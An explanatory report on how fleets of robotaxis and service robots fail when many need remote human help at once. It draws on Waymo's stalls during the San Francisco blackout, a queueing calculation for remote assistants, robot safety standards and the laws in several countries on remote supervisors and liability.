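| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out | Waymo |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. SFMTA says they spent a large majority of this time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

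The accounts agree on the main events but differ on when the trouble began. Waymo says it began at about 5 pm, but the city's records show a Waymo in a fire crew's way at 2:20 pm and calls to the hotline from about 3 pm. The first incident does not prove that the fleet was in trouble, since that car may have stopped for another reason. But the calls suggest that city staff noticed a problem up to two hours before Waymo's figures showed a surge.

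Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. Waymo stopped taking passengers about 55 minutes after the surge began, but most of the reports to the city came later. Even after bookings stop, a stuck car still needs an answer from an assistant or a visit from a recovery crew.

The city identified 42 incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked city buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes its staff missed many more incidents because they were busy running the service. It also acknowledges that it often cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. The ambulance and the two fires are stronger evidence because dispatch records link each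 to a particular car.

According to Waymo, 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power between noon and 11 pm. The company recorded 1,593 stoppage events, about two per car. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson later told KQED that the company's roadside teams or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved a car twice. The city counted at least four cases in which first responders moved a car.

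Several accounts miscount these events as cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo had only about 3,000 cars nationwide at the time of KQED's report, and fewer than 900 of them had been in the affected area.

Waymo objects that the 1,593 stops do not measure its effect on traffic, because not all of them involved dark signals. Some cars stopped because of erratic drivers, others in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. The company adds that cars that received help did not always need it. The objection to the total is fair, and the total also counts a two-minute wait and an hour-long blockage as one event each. However, only Waymo can sort the stops by cause and length, and it has kept the details confidential.

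The company also says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, the cars made more than three-quarters of the crossings without a two-minute stop, so they could usually handle the situation. The trouble came from the minority of crossings at which cars sent requests for help, because so many requests came within the same few hours.

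### How the queue for help grows

A simple calculation shows why the delays can grow so suddenly. It treats the cars and their assistants as a closed system, in which a fixed number of cars drive for a while, request help, wait for an answer and drive on. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue cannot be longer than the fleet.

The number of cars, 829, comes from Waymo's filing. KQED reported in March 2026 that the company employed 70 remote operators. The rest are assumptions:

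- all 829 cars are on the road at the same time;
- all 70 assistants are at work and help only these cars;
- each request takes 30 seconds to answer;
- a free assistant always takes the next request immediately.

Each assistant can then give two answers a minute, and all 70 together can give 140. When they are all busy, 140 cars a minute leave the queue, so a car takes an average of 829 / 140, or 5.9 minutes, to go through the whole cycle of driving, asking and waiting. Whatever part of this time it does not spend driving, it spends standing still:

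response time = 829 / 140 − minutes a car runs between requests

The response time includes the 30 seconds that the assistant needs, so it cannot be shorter than that. For this reason, no real queue forms until cars request help more often than about every 5.4 minutes.

| Minutes a car runs between requests | Average response with 70 assistants | Cars standing still | Average response with 140 assistants |
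|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 minutes | About 40 | 0.5 minutes |
| 5.4 | 0.5 minutes | 70 | 0.5 minutes |
| 4 | 1.9 minutes | About 270 | 0.5 minutes |
| 3 | 2.9 minutes | About 410 | 0.5 minutes |
| 2 | 3.9 minutes | About 550 | 1.0 minute |
| 1 | 4.9 minutes | About 690 | 2.0 minutes |

If cars request help every 5.4 minutes instead of every ten, passengers notice nothing. If the requests then come every two minutes, the average response takes 3.9 minutes, nearly eight times as long, and two-thirds of the fleet is standing still. A manager who watched only the response time would get little warning. Doubling the number of assistants cuts the response to about one minute. In practice, some queueing would begin a little earlier than the table shows, because requests come in bunches.

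The real capacity in San Francisco was lower than 140 answers a minute, because the 70 assistants served Waymo's whole fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. If Waymo had divided them among its cities in proportion to the number of cars, only about 19 would have been available for the 829 cars in San Francisco. A queue would then have formed once each car requested help more often than about every 21 minutes. If each car had made a request every two minutes, the average response would have taken 19 minutes. Waymo did not have to divide its assistants this way, because the other cities had no blackout. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told city supervisors that the company could increase assistance with demand. However, if the 70 assistants work in shifts, fewer than 70 were on duty.

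Some of the assumptions instead overstate the overload. The 829 cars did not all drive in the affected area at the same time, and Waymo began sending cars back to the depot at about 3 pm. The number of stoppages provides a rough check. With 70 assistants and each car requesting help after every two minutes of driving, cars would wait nearly four minutes on average, and 140 a minute would finish waiting. At that rate, the fleet would log 1,593 stoppages in about 12 minutes. It actually took 11 hours, although most of the stoppages may have come within a much shorter time. The calculation explains how an overload works, but it does not reconstruct what happened that evening.

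It also assumes that people handle the queue well. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith described weak systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests when too many come in. A poor system can cause much longer delays than a shortage of assistants would. Photographs from San Francisco also showed robotaxis blocking one another. If an assistant first spends half a minute helping the car at the back of a line, that car still cannot move until someone finds and helps the one at the front.

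### Removing the question

The cars could often have crossed at the dark signals, but a safety check that Waymo had added held them up because there were not enough people to give the confirmation it required. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars could not recognize a dark signal or lacked the rule for one.

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request confirmation less often. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. Staff can now inform the cars that a region has a blackout, which reduces the number of requests about dark signals. Waymo also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in these requests, so it can act sooner. In March, its representatives told the supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major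 incidents, but they could not say how many people it had added.

The calculation supports this choice, at least for delays. With 70 assistants, cars that ask every six minutes instead of every two do not queue. If the cars still asked every two minutes, doubling the assistants would leave a small queue, and Waymo would have to pay the extra people even on days without a blackout.

But with each confirmation it removes, Waymo also loses a chance for a person to catch a mistake. Waymo doesn't say how often an assistant told a car to stay put when it would otherwise have driven into danger. If assistants always agreed with the cars, the confirmations caused a lot of waiting and added little safety. But if they disagreed once in 100 crossings, they might have prevented dozens of bad decisions over the 7,000 crossings.

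Marking a blackout region helps only with blackouts, not with a flood, a parade or anything else that makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once. It also requires a working connection to the cars. Smith pointed out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote assistance. Something close to that probably happened in Wuhan.

### Two more halts in 2026

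On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people watched the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to World Journal's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論*. Afterwards, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, but nobody was injured, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). City officials said tow trucks took hours to arrive because they were stuck in the same traffic jam, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

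At one junction, a line of Waymos made things worse by waiting behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Drivers behind them took a while to realize that the line was not going to move. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". Mayor Daniel Lurie instead wrote that the immobilized cars had brought traffic to a standstill, according to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026). Both explanations are probably partly right, since the city's own shuttle buses were also stuck. Two weeks later, when another power cut affected traffic lights, Waymo paused part of its San Francisco service as a precaution.

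The halt on November 18 was also largely Waymo's own decision. Heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and at least two Waymos got stuck, one at a flooded junction. The company had followed the forecast and already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). At about 11 am it paused service throughout the Bay Area. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that it paused again at 4 am on November 23, before the next storm arrived.

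Only a few cars stalled on November 18, but every passenger lost the service. Because the cars run similar software, a weakness in one may exist in all of them, so the operator has good reason to stop the rest. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after some drove into flooded roads in Texas. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that the company later had to pause its Atlanta service because of flooding too. Some human taxi drivers also stop working in a storm, but each driver decides separately whether to go out.

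A planned pause is much better for the city than hundreds of cars stuck in the road, but it makes little difference to someone who needs a ride and has no other way to travel.

### Robots in buildings and on pavements

Hospital, hotel and restaurant robots have the same weakness, because they too share networks, maps and software. A power cut in a hotel could stop the lifts and the Wi-Fi, leaving even fully charged robots stuck on their floors. A faulty map update could send every delivery robot in a hospital to the wrong side of a locked door. The consequences would usually be milder than on a road, because a nurse or porter can push a stopped robot aside. But they would not be milder if the robots were carrying urgent medicines and nobody was free to deliver them.

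The queue calculation applies to any robots that share remote helpers. What matters is how many robots there are for each helper, and how long a request takes:

shortest interval without a queue = (robots per helper − 1) × minutes per request

At Serve Robotics, one supervisor covers four robots and each request takes 30 seconds, so each robot can ask for help every minute and a half without a queue forming. At Cognicept, one remote worker covers 300 robots. If requests there also take 30 seconds, a queue forms when each robot asks more often than about every two and a half hours. That staffing may be enough on an ordinary day, when the robots get stuck at different times. But if the Wi-Fi fails briefly in a building with 300 robots and each needs a restart from the same remote worker, the last robot waits two and a half hours.

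## What must a robot be able to do safely by itself?

A robot that works with nobody beside it must be able to avoid hurting people on its own. At the least, it must detect anyone in its path, keep its speed and force low, stop when something goes wrong and stay safe when it loses its connection. It must also stop in a suitable place, because a stopped robot can be dangerous too. The technical standards for service robots are voluntary, but from January 20, 2027, a European Union law will require many of these abilities in robots sold there.

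### Making one robot safe, step by step

The hospital robot that takes an antibiotic from the basement pharmacy to a fourth-floor ward poses hazards that safety engineers deal with in a fixed order. They first try to design each hazard away, then add protective functions against the remaining risk, and only then rely on warnings and training. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes this order a legal duty for manufacturers. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the second edition of ISO 13482, follows the same order for most hazards and adds testing at the end.

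The manufacturer starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the robot could injure someone and estimates how severe and how likely each injury is. The list has to include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means uses that the manufacturer does not intend but can predict people will try. On a ward, a nurse might stack boxes on the lid until they block a camera, or a visiting child might try to ride the robot. Someone could also be injured without any misuse, for example if a patient with a walking frame steps out of a doorway right in front of the robot.

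A robot's physical design can provide protection that works even when the software has crashed. One example is using motors that cannot drive the robot faster than half a metre per second. At that speed, a loaded robot weighing 80 kg has 10 joules of kinetic energy. At 1 metre per second, a slow walk, it has 40, because the energy depends on the square of the speed. Rounded corners also protect people without relying on software, as do heavy batteries near the floor, which make the robot harder to tip over.

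Protective functions, such as braking for a person, deal with the risks that design cannot remove. They come second because they need working sensors and software. Warnings and training come last because they depend on what people know and notice. Staff can learn where the stop button is, and a light can show which way the robot will turn, but visitors get no training and some patients cannot see the light.

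The manufacturer then tests whether all this works, and the hospital should test it again in its own building. Useful tests include braking with a full load on a ramp, approaching a glass door, meeting a person lying on the floor, and losing the Wi-Fi halfway to the ward. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable users to test the safety functions, where applicable. A hospital would be wise to repeat the tests after adding a route or receiving a software update.

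### What the protective functions do

Person detection helps only if the robot detects someone early enough to stop:

detection distance = distance the robot travels while stopping + distance the person walks in that time

Suppose a robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. A person is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a common assumption in machine safety. If the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, it needs 1.3 seconds and 0.8 metres to stop. The person covers 2.1 metres in that time, so the robot must detect them at least 2.9 metres away. At half a metre per second, it can detect them as late as 1.6 metres away. If a blind corner leaves only two metres of view, the robot has to slow down before it reaches the corner. ISO tells engineers who use standard figures like these to consider whether they suit elderly people and children.

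A very sensitive detector causes needless stops, like those of the CoBots in bright sunlight.

Speed limits can vary by place, so the robot might drive faster in the basement than on the ward. A force limit stops or reverses a motor when it meets unexpected resistance. Force limits matter most for robots with arms, but they also matter for a powered drawer that could close on a nurse's fingers.

A protective stop is automatic, while an emergency stop normally begins when a person presses a button. Under the Machinery Regulation, the button must be clearly visible, quick to reach and work in every operating mode. The stop must hold until somebody deliberately releases it, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one.

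The Regulation treats the emergency stop only as a backup to other protection. This is especially important for a robot that works alone, because in a corridor at night the only person near the button may be the one the robot has pinned against the wall.

Losing the connection must not create a hazard either. Under European Union rules, a machine whose network or power fails must not start unexpectedly, must still be able to stop, and must either keep its protective devices working or stop. The hospital robot should therefore use its own computer to detect people and brake. If it relied on a distant server to check its camera images for people, it would lose that protection if the Wi-Fi failed.

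A manual release lets a person move a robot that cannot move itself. Many robots have brakes that lock when the power fails, which keeps them from rolling down a ramp but also keeps a porter from pushing them out of a doorway. A lever that frees the wheels solves this if the porter knows where it is. ISO's draft has a separate clause on moving a robot in an emergency.

### How reliable must a safety function be?

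Protective functions can fail too, so engineers give each one a performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest), based on how often it may fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when needed, for example if the scanner can no longer trigger the brakes. The levels come from ISO 13849, a general standard for machine controls, and ISO's draft adopts its approach. The right-hand column applies the levels to a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 12 hours a day.

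| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour of running | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 44 to 438 |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 13 to 44 |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 4 to 13 |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.04 to 0.4 |

Most of these failures would injure nobody, because nobody would be in front of the robot at the time. The safety level a function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. Braking for a patient in front of an 80 kg robot therefore needs a higher level than keeping a soft drawer from closing too hard.

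A performance level applies to one function, so a supplier who advertises a "level d robot" should say which function has that level. The level also does not measure how well a robot recognizes people. A scanner 20 cm above the floor can work perfectly for years and still miss a patient lying below its beam. Unnecessary stops do not count against the level either, because engineers regard a fault that stops the robot needlessly as a safe failure, even if an antibiotic arrives too late as a result.

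### Which standards apply, and who has to follow them

A standard is a technical document that manufacturers can choose to follow. ISO's draft uses "shall" for its requirements, but they bind only those who want to claim they meet the standard, unless a law, a purchase contract or an insurer requires compliance.

ISO 13482 covers the design of service robots for personal and professional use. In June 2026 the 2014 edition was still current, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. The testing company Intertek already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate is for.

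The 2024 draft excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, medical devices and flying robots, and it has no requirements for road traffic or carrying passengers. It therefore does not cover robotaxis. Many cleaning robots have their own standards. The draft also deals primarily with human safety, so a robot that often stops without hurting anyone and leaves medicines in the lift could still meet it.

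A different standard, ISO 31101, applies to the organisation that runs the robots. *Robotics — Application services provided by service robots* (first edition, November 2023) sets requirements for that organisation's safety management system. Its examples of services include carrying goods to hospital patients and food to restaurant customers. Several organisations can meet the standard together, provided they leave out none of its requirements. This suits a hospital that rents its robots, because the hospital controls the corridors and the supplier controls the software. ISO notes that a safety management system may not carry over directly to a different robot, place or group of users, so a hospital that moves its robots from the pharmacy corridor to a children's ward should review its system.

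In the United States and Canada, manufacturers can use UL 3300. Its current edition, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024), includes commercial robots that can keep operating without help from a trained person. It excludes robots that move patients and restaurant robots that don't bring food directly to customers, so a robot that only carries dirty dishes back to the kitchen appears not to be covered.

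The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, added UL 3300 to its list of test standards on December 31, 2025. According to OSHA's notice in the Federal Register (2025), a recognized laboratory's approval counts only for equipment that OSHA rules already require a third party to test, so the listing alone does not oblige a restaurant to buy a certified robot.

### What European law will require from January 2027

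The Machinery Regulation is binding. It replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The requirements described here come from the consolidated text of May 29, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Regulation on July 8 to align it with the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has officially listed for showing compliance, authorities presume that the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another solution but must then show that it is safe. ISO's draft has an annex that links its clauses to the Regulation.

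The Regulation has special rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines that can perform all their essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. The hospital robot fits this description. Its manufacturer will have to ensure that:

- it works inside a protected enclosure, or detects people, domestic animals and other obstacles near it, or both, depending on the risk assessment;
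- its own control system performs the safety functions, even while a distant person is giving it orders;
- a steering failure does not make it unsafe;
- it does not hit or trap anyone on its way to the charging station;
- its instructions describe where it may travel and work, and where its danger zones are.

In an open hospital corridor an enclosure is impractical, so the robot will need to detect people.

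Where relevant, the robot must also have a "supervisory function" that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may only start the robot, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while they can see the area directly or through cameras. These are design rules for the manufacturer and do not cover duties to appoint a supervisor.

If this function is not active, the robot must not be able to operate. When the Wi-Fi fails, the supervisor no longer receives anything, so on a strict reading the robot has to stop at once, even in a doorway. But the Regulation also requires that a lost connection does not lead to a hazardous situation, and a robot that holds a fire door open is a hazard. A manufacturer might reasonably argue that driving two metres to a safe spot is part of stopping safely, but the wording does not settle this.

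The Regulation does not cover robotaxis because they are motor vehicles, which have their own approval rules. It probably does not cover robot vacuum cleaners for the home either, because they are household appliances subject to other EU product laws.

### When stopping is dangerous, and when moving is

Designers usually treat stopping as the safe response to trouble, and it usually is for a slow robot in a wide, empty corridor. Engineers often prefer that a car in traffic pull over before it stops. A collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 showed how dangerous pulling over first can be.

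A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so it made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash.

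The brakes and steering had worked, so even the highest performance level for both would not have prevented the dragging. The car moved again because its software had misidentified what it had hit. The Machinery Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stop only if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. That rule does not apply to cars, but the car lacked such a check.

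A stricter rule would keep the robot still after any unexpected contact until a person has checked the situation. Robots under this rule could need help often, as the STRANDS robots did when they needed a push nearly three times a day after bumping into something. Waiting for help is a bigger problem on a road, where a stopped car blocks a lane and can be hit by other traffic.

The hospital robot is more likely to make the opposite mistake, stopping when it should keep moving. Suppose it stops in the ward doorway during a fire alarm. Nobody is under it, but the fire door cannot close and staff cannot get beds past it. Driving on for two metres would have been safer. Whether the robot should stop or move depends on whether someone may be touching it, what it is blocking, and whether it can still detect people.

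| Situation | Safer response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has hit something that it cannot identify | Stay still until a person has looked | Moving could crush or drag someone |
| The network fails, but the sensors and brakes work | Drive slowly to a marked waiting place | The robot can still avoid people, and the doorway stays clear |
| The scanner fails in a doorway | Stop at once; staff release the wheels and push it clear | The robot can no longer detect who is beside it |
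| A fire alarm sounds while the robot is in a fire door | Clear the door, then stop | The door has to close |

A hospital can prepare for these situations by marking doorways, lift entrances and fire doors on the robot's map as places where it should not stop if it has a choice. The Wuhan robotaxis, by contrast, seem to have stopped wherever they were. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses the problem by requiring an emergency stop to act quickly "without creating additional risks" and to trigger protective movements where necessary.

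### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In early 2026, employees at a branch of the hot-pot chain Haidilao in Cupertino, California, had trouble stopping a humanoid robot that was right in front of them. The robot was dancing for guests when it struck a table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tried to pull it away, and two more had to help. According to Fox LA's *'Unstoppable' dancing robot causes chaos at California restaurant*, it kept marching in place while they held it, until staff deactivated it. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that it kept going for another minute after they stepped in. Nobody was injured.

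Haidilao said that the robot was "not malfunctioning or out of control" (eWeek, *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*). Staff had brought it closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, which left too little space for its routine. An employee said that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*). Both explanations could be true, and neither involves a software fault.

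The employees' difficulty in stopping the robot is more worrying than the spilled sauce. One of them held the robot with one hand and a phone in the other, apparently looking for the controls in an app, Jacobs writes in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*. The staff had no quick way to stop the robot, though it may have had a stop button that they did not know about or could not reach.

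An emergency stop button within easy reach would probably have ended the dance in seconds, without anyone having to grip a machine with swinging arms. It would not have prevented the first blow to the table, since nobody had a reason to press it before then. Cutting the power can also make a two-legged robot fall over, which is dangerous next to guests and pots of boiling broth, so the emergency stop would have to leave the robot standing or lower it gently.

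Earlier steps in the safety process could have prevented the blow itself. The manufacturer could easily foresee that a guest might want the robot to come closer. It could make the dance start only when the sensors detect enough free space, and make the arms stop when they meet resistance. Even if the manufacturer had chosen to follow UL 3300, the standard would probably not have required either measure, because it appears not to cover a restaurant robot that only dances and does not bring food to customers.

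## When does the law require a human supervisor?

Laws on driverless cars usually require a company to have people who can respond to the cars remotely, but laws on indoor robots seldom require a supervisor. In the European Union, a hotel or hospital will have to assign someone to oversee a robot only if the robot uses AI that the law classes as high-risk, and that duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest. Very few rules limit how many robots one person may oversee, although that number largely determines how long a stuck robot waits for help.

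The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to build a supervisory function into some robots, but it does not require anyone to employ a supervisor.

### How the laws compare

| Rules | Must a company assign a person? | What must the person be able to do? | How many robots per person? | Who answers for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Yes | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | No limit | The manufacturer for defects; others under national law |
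| Germany, driverless vehicles | Yes, a technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres, switch off the driving system, contact passengers | No fixed limit | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault |
| Japan, driverless services | Yes, on board or at a distance | Monitor the vehicle and respond to stops and accidents | No fixed limit | Usually the company that runs the vehicle |
| Japan, pavement delivery robots | Yes, at a distance | Monitor and control the robot | No fixed limit | Whoever is at fault, or the manufacturer for defects |
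| United Kingdom, driverless vehicles | A licensed company must oversee each trip | Detect problems and respond to them | Left to later regulations | The insurer first, which can then claim from others |
| California, driverless cars | Yes, but not one for each car | Answer emergency calls and control a stopped car | No limit; the company explains its staffing | The company, which must prove that it can pay |
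| Texas, pavement delivery robots | Yes | Monitor or control the robot | No limit | The company, which must carry insurance |
| China, driverless taxis | Yes, at least at a distance | Monitor the car and step in | Three | In Shenzhen, the car's owner or manager first |

China's limit of three cars per person comes from a trial guide that its transport ministry issued in 2023. If San Francisco had applied it during the blackout of December 2025, Waymo would have needed 277 people on duty for the 829 cars in the affected area. It reportedly employed 70 for its whole fleet. With three cars per person and 30 seconds per answer, a queue forms only if each car needs help more than once every 90 seconds, including the time for the answer.

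Such a limit is expensive. If remote staff cost as much as drivers, a company that pays one person for every three cars spends a third of what it saved by removing the drivers.

### Which robots the AI Act covers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the manufacturer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and override it or stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automatic system proposes without checking it enough.

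Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a hospital, that could be a porter who knows what the robot's error messages mean and can stop the robot without first asking a manager.

The porter does not have to watch the robot all the time, because Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. One porter could be responsible for 40 robots, as long as the oversight remained effective. The Act sets no numerical limit.

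A robot can fall into the high-risk class in two ways. The first applies when its AI is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second applies when the AI is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as identifying people by their faces from a distance, recognizing emotions or selecting job applicants.

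| Robot | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Restaurant robot that avoids people with a conventional laser scanner | Probably not |
| Hospital delivery robot that relies on machine learning to brake for people | Possibly, but machinery has special treatment |
| Lobby robot that infers guests' emotions from their faces | Normally yes, because of its use |
| Robot that is a medical device and needs outside assessment | Yes |
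| Robotaxi | Not directly; EU vehicle-approval law applies instead |

The hospital robot is the hardest case. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this includes a camera system that the manufacturer trains once and then leaves unchanged. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also changed the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists machinery as a "special case" under these amendments. The AI requirements for such robots will therefore probably come through machinery law, which does not oblige a hospital to assign a human supervisor.

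The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by July 29. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hotel that buys an emotion-reading lobby robot today may therefore never have to assign someone to oversee it under Article 26.

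### Who pays when a robot causes harm in Europe

The revised Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate people injured by defective products. The AI Act does not cover compensation for injuries. EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products, including software, that reach the market after that date.

Suppose an update makes the hospital robot worse at detecting people and it knocks down a patient. The patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This can be hard without access to the software, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The manufacturer remains responsible for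 updates under its control, so it cannot defend itself by arguing that the robot was safe when sold.

The manufacturer also remains liable for a defect when a supervisor fails to intervene. If a porter should have pressed the stop button and did not, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.

The Directive is much less useful when a robot merely stops working. A restaurant cannot use it to claim an evening's lost takings, because it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The restaurant has to rely on its contract with the supplier. If a hospital kept too few staff to deliver an urgent medicine after its robots failed, the patient's claim against the hospital would depend on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate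 directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor must be a natural person, not just a company. When a vehicle cannot continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must also switch off the driving system when necessary and contact the passengers if the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition.

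This arrangement involves a human only in difficult moments. The supervisor does not steer and need not watch every vehicle continuously. The vehicle's keeper, normally the operator in the case of a robotaxi, is liable for accidents even when not at fault and must also insure the supervisor.

If the radio link to the supervisor fails, German law requires the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition by itself. It must stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights. This is sensible for one vehicle, but if a network fault cuts off a whole fleet, the same rule makes every vehicle stop, as seems to have happened in Wuhan. The safety of other traffic then depends only on how well each vehicle chooses where to stop.

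Japan changed its Road Traffic Act in April 2023 to permit driverless services. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must assign a supervisor who rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. The company must also send someone to the scene after an accident. If the remote monitoring equipment stops working properly, the supervisor has to end the automated trip, so a lost connection normally stops the vehicle in Japan too.

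The same amendment created a category for remotely operated delivery robots. They may travel on pavements at up to 6 km/h, must give way to pedestrians and need an emergency stop button that bystanders can reach. The company must notify the commission in advance but does not need a permit. This lighter requirement is reasonable because a slow robot on a pavement can do far less damage than a car. However, the category covers only robots that a person can control from a distance, so a company cannot use it to run a robot with no remote staff.

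The United Kingdom assigns responsibility mainly to companies. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives. For trips with no responsible person on board, a separately licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The Act leaves the details, including any staffing levels, to later regulations. The government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then claim from whoever was responsible, so an injured pedestrian does not have to work out which company made the mistake.

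### California's rules for remote staff

California has the most detailed rules on the people who oversee driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, adopted the rules on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). This was the DMV's first major revision of its regulations since it allowed driverless testing in 2018.

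The California DMV's rules treat remote assistants and remote drivers separately. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the DMV revised both definitions to match SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, after companies objected to the earlier wording.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a remote driver to have a DMV permit, a driving licence held for at least three years and a nearly clean record. A remote assistant needs only a valid licence, plus training and certification for each type of request. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these requirements to commercial services. The lighter requirements cover the job that caused the bottleneck in San Francisco, because the people who answered Waymo's questions about dark traffic lights were remote assistants.

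The rules for assistants do not limit the number of cars per person, but a company must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs at a given time. It must also tell the DMV its response times and the average and maximum delay on the connection to the cars. Officials can question this information, but a company could describe its normal staffing accurately and still have too few people in a blackout.

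The assistants can work from outside California, and even outside the United States. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, reports that the DMV accepts foreign driving licences. It also says that remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, while remote drivers of cars have no such limit. But companies must explain how they will prevent fatigue among remote drivers.

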